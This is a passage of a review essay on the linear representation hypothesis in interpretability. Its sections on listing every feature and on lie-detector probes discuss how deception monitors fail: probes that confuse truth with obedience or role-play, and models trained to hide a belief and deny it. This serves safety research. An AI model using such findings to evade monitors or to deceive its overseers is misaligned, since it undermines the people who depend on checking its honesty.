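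Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that model even if equivalent models have different geometries. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that this fact is about the weights and the training run. Anyone who wants to generalise has to show that it holds across runs.

Research on training makes this objection stronger than they allow. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that equivalent weights can behave differently once training continues. Kim took a saved model with 124 million parameters, enlarged some matrices and shrank their partners to compensate. This barely changed the model's loss at first, but after further training its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points worse than that of an unedited copy. The coordinates that training produces may therefore carry information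 about what the model learned. KeyDiff's success in both Llama and Qwen models is some evidence that they do. Arditi and colleagues partly met the demand for stability by finding a refusal direction in all 13 of their models.

A convention could also select one model from each set of equivalent models. Kim proves that for each pair of matrices there is exactly one way to divide the scale between them so that both have the same overall size. Adopting this scaling would make the lengths of keys comparable between models, but not cosines, which don't depend on overall scale and change only under the uneven stretches that the convention still allows.

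The last objection is that all this relabels assumptions researchers already knew about. Park, Choe and Veitch had already separated measuring from steering and stated their inner product in 2024. Yao and colleagues reply that stating it allowed Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues to ask whether the right angles came from the model or from the whitening. That reply is fair, and the point about keys shows that recording assumptions can catch something people had missed. But stating the inner product wasn't enough to answer the question, which required experiments with shuffled word vectors.

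## What rests on the loose term, and the case for leaving it loose

Most papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis use it to justify a method rather than test it. Lee and colleagues sorted 67 papers that use the hypothesis into eight groups, some of which overlap.

| What the papers do with the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Justify a method, such as probing, steering or a sparse autoencoder | 38 |
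| Report examples that support it | 11 |
| Discuss its limits | 7 |
| Report counterexamples | 6 |
| Derive other theoretical results from it | 5 |
| Give theoretical arguments for it | 4 |
| Test it statistically | 2 |
| Study when it holds | 1 |

Only two of the 38 papers in the largest group are also among those with supporting examples. The sample isn't random, and some papers in that group are quite critical of linear methods, including Sutter and colleagues' work on how causal claims become empty when any map is allowed.

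If the hypothesis were false for some model and layer, the theoretical results derived from it would not apply there. The measurements in the 38 papers would stand, but the researchers would lose a reason for choosing a linear method and expecting it to work elsewhere. They might also have missed a better one. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

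### What each method needs

The methods don't all need the same thing to be true.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the feature's value on the inputs where people will use the probe |
| Steering vector | Adding the vector has the intended effect, at the strength and on the prompts where people will use it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sums of a few fixed vectors, and the encoder can read each vector's strength |
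| Removal by projection | Nothing outside the deleted directions carries the feature |

A probe can work even if the activation isn't a sum of features, and a steering vector can work even if the model never uses that direction itself. An autoencoder needs features to be both stored as a sum and readable. Removal by projection, which deletes the part of each activation along chosen directions, is the most demanding because it depends on everything left in the activation.

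Deleting the best direction for reading a concept may not remove the concept, as the made-up model of truth from the first section shows. A true statement adds (1, 0), a false one adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature adds $s$ times (1, 1). The best probe has the weights (1, −1). If we delete that direction, a true statement ends up at $(s + \tfrac12,\ s + \tfrac12)$ and a false one at $(s - \tfrac12,\ s - \tfrac12)$. As long as $s$ stays between −0.4 and 0.4, the sign of the first entry still separates true statements from false ones. Deleting (1, 0) instead leaves $(0, s)$, which contains nothing about truth.

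Some concepts have no direction to delete. In the toy version of Othello, the activation is $(s, m)$ and a disc is black when $s = m$. If all four cases are equally common, the average activation is $(0, 0)$ for both black and white discs, so the difference-in-means vector is zero. A small non-linear probe can still read the colour perfectly. If linear probes fail after a removal, that shows only that the concept is no longer linearly readable. Later layers aren't linear, so they may still be able to use it.

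### Theorems about the last layer, experiments in the middle

Lee and colleagues' main example of borrowed support concerns layers. Park, Choe and Veitch proved their theorems for the final activation. Yibo Jiang and colleagues (2024) likewise argued that softmax and the usual training loss promote linear structure there. But the experiments that people cite alongside these theorems mostly give their best results earlier in the network:

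- Probes for "mine" and "yours" reach 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of Othello-GPT's seven layers.
- Probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and decline towards the end.
- Probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through.
- In a study of six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28.

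A paper that steers a model at layer 15 can therefore cite a theorem about the last layer and experiments on a different feature, even though neither supports its method. Lee and colleagues say this creates an "illusion" that theory justifies the method.

The theorem about steering doesn't apply to the middle layers because the layers that follow aren't linear. Suppose $r$ is the reading along some direction in a middle layer, and a later neuron turns it into log-odds of $\text{ReLU}(r - 2)$. Starting from $r = 0$, adding 1 or 2 to $r$ doesn't change the log-odds, but adding 4 raises them by 2. At the last layer, equal steps always change the log-odds by equal amounts.

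In an appendix, Lee and colleagues suggest that the three notions can be unified at any layer. If the same vector $v$ is both the step between word pairs and the probe, adding $\alpha v$ raises the probe's reading by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $v$. This also holds for a random vector, and it doesn't show how adding $\alpha v$ affects the model's output.

None of this undermines the experiments, since a probe that works at layer 15 is evidence about layer 15 even without a theorem. But the theorems don't explain the experiments, and three of the studies that found non-linear shapes did so at the last layer, where the theory might suggest they are least likely. Other researchers have proposed reasons why middle layers give better representations in general, but not why those representations should be more linear.

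### Listing every feature

Some safety arguments depend on the hypothesis much more than any single experiment does. Elhage and colleagues proposed listing all of a model's features as a way to be confident that it would never do things like "deliberately deceive". If the list is complete, researchers can check that no feature, and no circuit built from the features, amounts to deception. Elhage and colleagues describe this only as a significant step towards ruling out certain circuits, and hoped it would also catch problems nobody had thought to look for.

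A complete list of a model's features is possible only if the strong claim is true and directions represent all the features the model uses. Each activation must also be a sum of a few fixed vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the feature directions could use compressed sensing to "unfold" an activation into that of a larger imaginary network with one neuron per feature, but this works only for such sums. The list would also have to include rare features. By Olah's estimate in 2024, even the autoencoder with 13 million features had found at most about one per cent of Claude's. A feature for a kind of deception that the model rarely uses is the sort that would be missing.

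Next, someone has to say what each feature stands for. In the same 2024 update, Anthropic distinguishes a feature's specificity (when the feature is active, is the concept present?) from its sensitivity (when the concept is present, is the feature active?). Researchers usually check specificity, because they can do so by reading the texts on which a feature is active. The safety argument depends on sensitivity, because the absence of activity in a "deception" feature is reassuring only if the feature activates whenever the model deceives. To measure sensitivity, Anthropic had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts. The search found too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure sensitivity for that concept, and rare deception would pose the same problem.

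There may also be no single deception feature to find. A deceiving model might combine a feature for the true answer, one for what the user believes and one for stating something false, all of which it also needs for writing fiction. Finding deception would then require inspecting the connections between features, and the number that describes a connection is meaningful on its own only if features add. Even then, the number can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Two features that are never active together can therefore have a strong connection in the weights that plays no part in what the model does. A check for dangerous circuits would produce false alarms, and someone would need a reason to dismiss each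 one.

The argument first needs a definition of deception in terms of features. Without one, a person could read the whole list and not know what to look for.

### Monitoring a model with a lie probe

The other safety argument needs only one readable feature, not a complete list. Researchers train a linear probe on honest and deceptive answers, run it while the model is in use, and treat a low score as evidence that the model isn't lying. This works only if the probe detects the right feature and still detects it on inputs unlike its training data.

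von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight linear probes from earlier work. They asked three models questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged, first as an ordinary assistant and then in the role of, say, a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant would say. On these data, a probe could succeed just by noticing the role-play instruction. So in a second test they placed the true and the false answer after the same role-play instruction.

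A third test checked whether the probe could distinguish truth from obedience to instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to score "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]". The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The scores give the probability that a randomly chosen true answer ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

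| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same role-play instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

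The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the instructions require the wrong answer, so the true answer is not always the obedient one. The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but the probe also did best on the role-play answers, which were not in its training data.

All five probes are linear and read the same model. A linear probe for truth evidently exists on these inputs, so Lee and colleagues' proposed definition would count truth as linearly represented, given a suitable tolerance. Yet two of the other four probes did worse than guessing on the role-play answers, and all four confused truth with obedience. "Truth is linearly represented" means only that some linear probe works, so it doesn't establish that the particular probe a monitor relies on works. The new probe may also have undiscovered confusions.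 On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's tests for specific confusions but scored only 0.171 on role-play.

Whether these answers are lies depends on the definition. A model playing a flat-earther isn't obviously trying to deceive anyone. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore looked for models that say one thing and believe another. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and checked the models' written reasoning for the hidden belief. One model, for example, believed its user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

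They compared detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, for which guessing would give 0.5. The median for a probe based on honesty instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and for the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.81 to 0.65. The drop isn't specific to linear probes, since the researchers also considered small non-linear networks when they tuned the detectors. Part of it may come from the threshold, which they set so that each probe would flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies. By the ranking measure used in the table above, both probes still scored 0.75 on the models trained to lie. An earlier study had reported that a similar probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms, but the figure fell to 73.2 per cent when Cooney and colleagues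 corrected an error in the code that set the threshold.

"Deception" may also be too broad to be one feature. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single all-purpose probe improved the ranking score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. Those best probes were chosen after seeing the results, though tests on artificial data suggested that knowing the type in advance could achieve the same gain.

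More encouragingly, *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a very diverse set of falsehoods detect sabotage in long transcripts and catch models that lie about a hidden goal. This fits von Klinski and colleagues' results, in which linear probes that differed mainly in their training data had widely varying scores.

How much the failures matter depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues separate a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95 per cent that it does not believe it has a certain goal. A probe that picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying is good enough for the weak hope. The strong hope requires an exact feature, a known error rate on the inputs that matter, and a way to establish what a model believes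 without relying on another lie detector. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

### Neurons instead of directions

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been looking at the wrong units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and says the exact figure depends on what counts as a single job.

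The essay also reinterprets some of the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found that a car feature in an image network seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. On this view, a neuron that seems to mix topics usually started with one of them and extended to the others. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

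Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (Saint John). Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

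This doesn't do away with directions. Each neuron has a fixed vector $w_i$, and a layer of neurons adds

$$h_1w_1 + h_2w_2 + \dots$$

to the residual stream, where $h_i$ is the neuron's output on the current input. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The formula is the 2022 definition with neuron outputs as the features. It holds exactly, but it would also hold for random weights, so it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. The empirical claim is that the numbers $h_i$ mean something.

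Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested that claim by having AI agents describe each neuron. Using the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

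Neurons do have two advantages over other lists of directions. We know exactly how many there are, and because the network applies its non-linear step to each neuron separately, the choice of axes isn't arbitrary, whereas in the residual stream it largely is.

So the plan to list every feature would start with a complete list of neurons, though that list would leave out what attention layers write to the residual stream. A model with a million neurons would have two million positive and negative sides, of which 2 to 4 per cent, or 40,000 to 80,000, would be unexplained. The vectors $w_i$ still overlap in the residual stream, so the misleading connections that Turner and colleagues describe remain possible.

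Researchers also disagree about how few neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron outputs in one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5 per cent. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons a person would have to deal with when tracing a computation rose about twentyfold.

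For monitoring, the change is smaller. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on examples. A neuron's description also needs a stated set of inputs, just as a probe does. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire, the company behind both Cammarata's essay and its companion, that how interpretable neurons look depends on the data used to test them. This matters because interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

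### Definitions that change with the research

Olah has done as much as anyone to define the hypothesis, but he doesn't want the definition fixed. In the 2024 update he writes that definitions "can and should change and be fluid in research", that he isn't confident any of his own will last, and that imperfect theories can still be productive. His view has some historical support, since researchers developed probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders without agreeing on what a linear representation was. A strict definition in 2022 might also have discouraged work on whatever it excluded, such as circular representations.

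One can also argue that methods should be judged by their results. If a probe catches lies on the inputs where people use it, they don't need a theory of why it works. Hewitt is close to this position. He grants that linear probes and additive steering work well, and wants researchers to focus on strong evaluations and on what works best for controlling and monitoring models. But he has found steering vectors that don't add or scale, so, unlike Olah, he advises people not to build their intuitions on linearity at all, because they may then expect an intervention to behave simply when it won't.

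Judging by results works well for uses that researchers can test, but it helps less with the cases that worry them most. Cooney and colleagues note that nobody has examples of highly capable misaligned models to test a detector on, so any claim about such a model has to be extrapolated from something else. People are then tempted to fall back on the general hypothesis, and its vagueness is most harmful in these cases. Lee and colleagues complain that the hypothesis has become a "slogan" for motivating linear methods, and they call the resulting claims "not even wrong", a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

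This complaint and Olah's view conflict less than they seem to. Olah recommends the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* as an account of how definitions improve. In it, an imaginary class discusses the rule that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. The students keep finding solids that break the rule and revising what they mean by a solid, which they can do because each definition is exact enough for someone to find an exception. The definition of a linear representation changed in the same way. The 2022 version gave each feature one direction, so when Engels and colleagues found the days of the week represented on a circle, Olah could see which part of the definition to give up.
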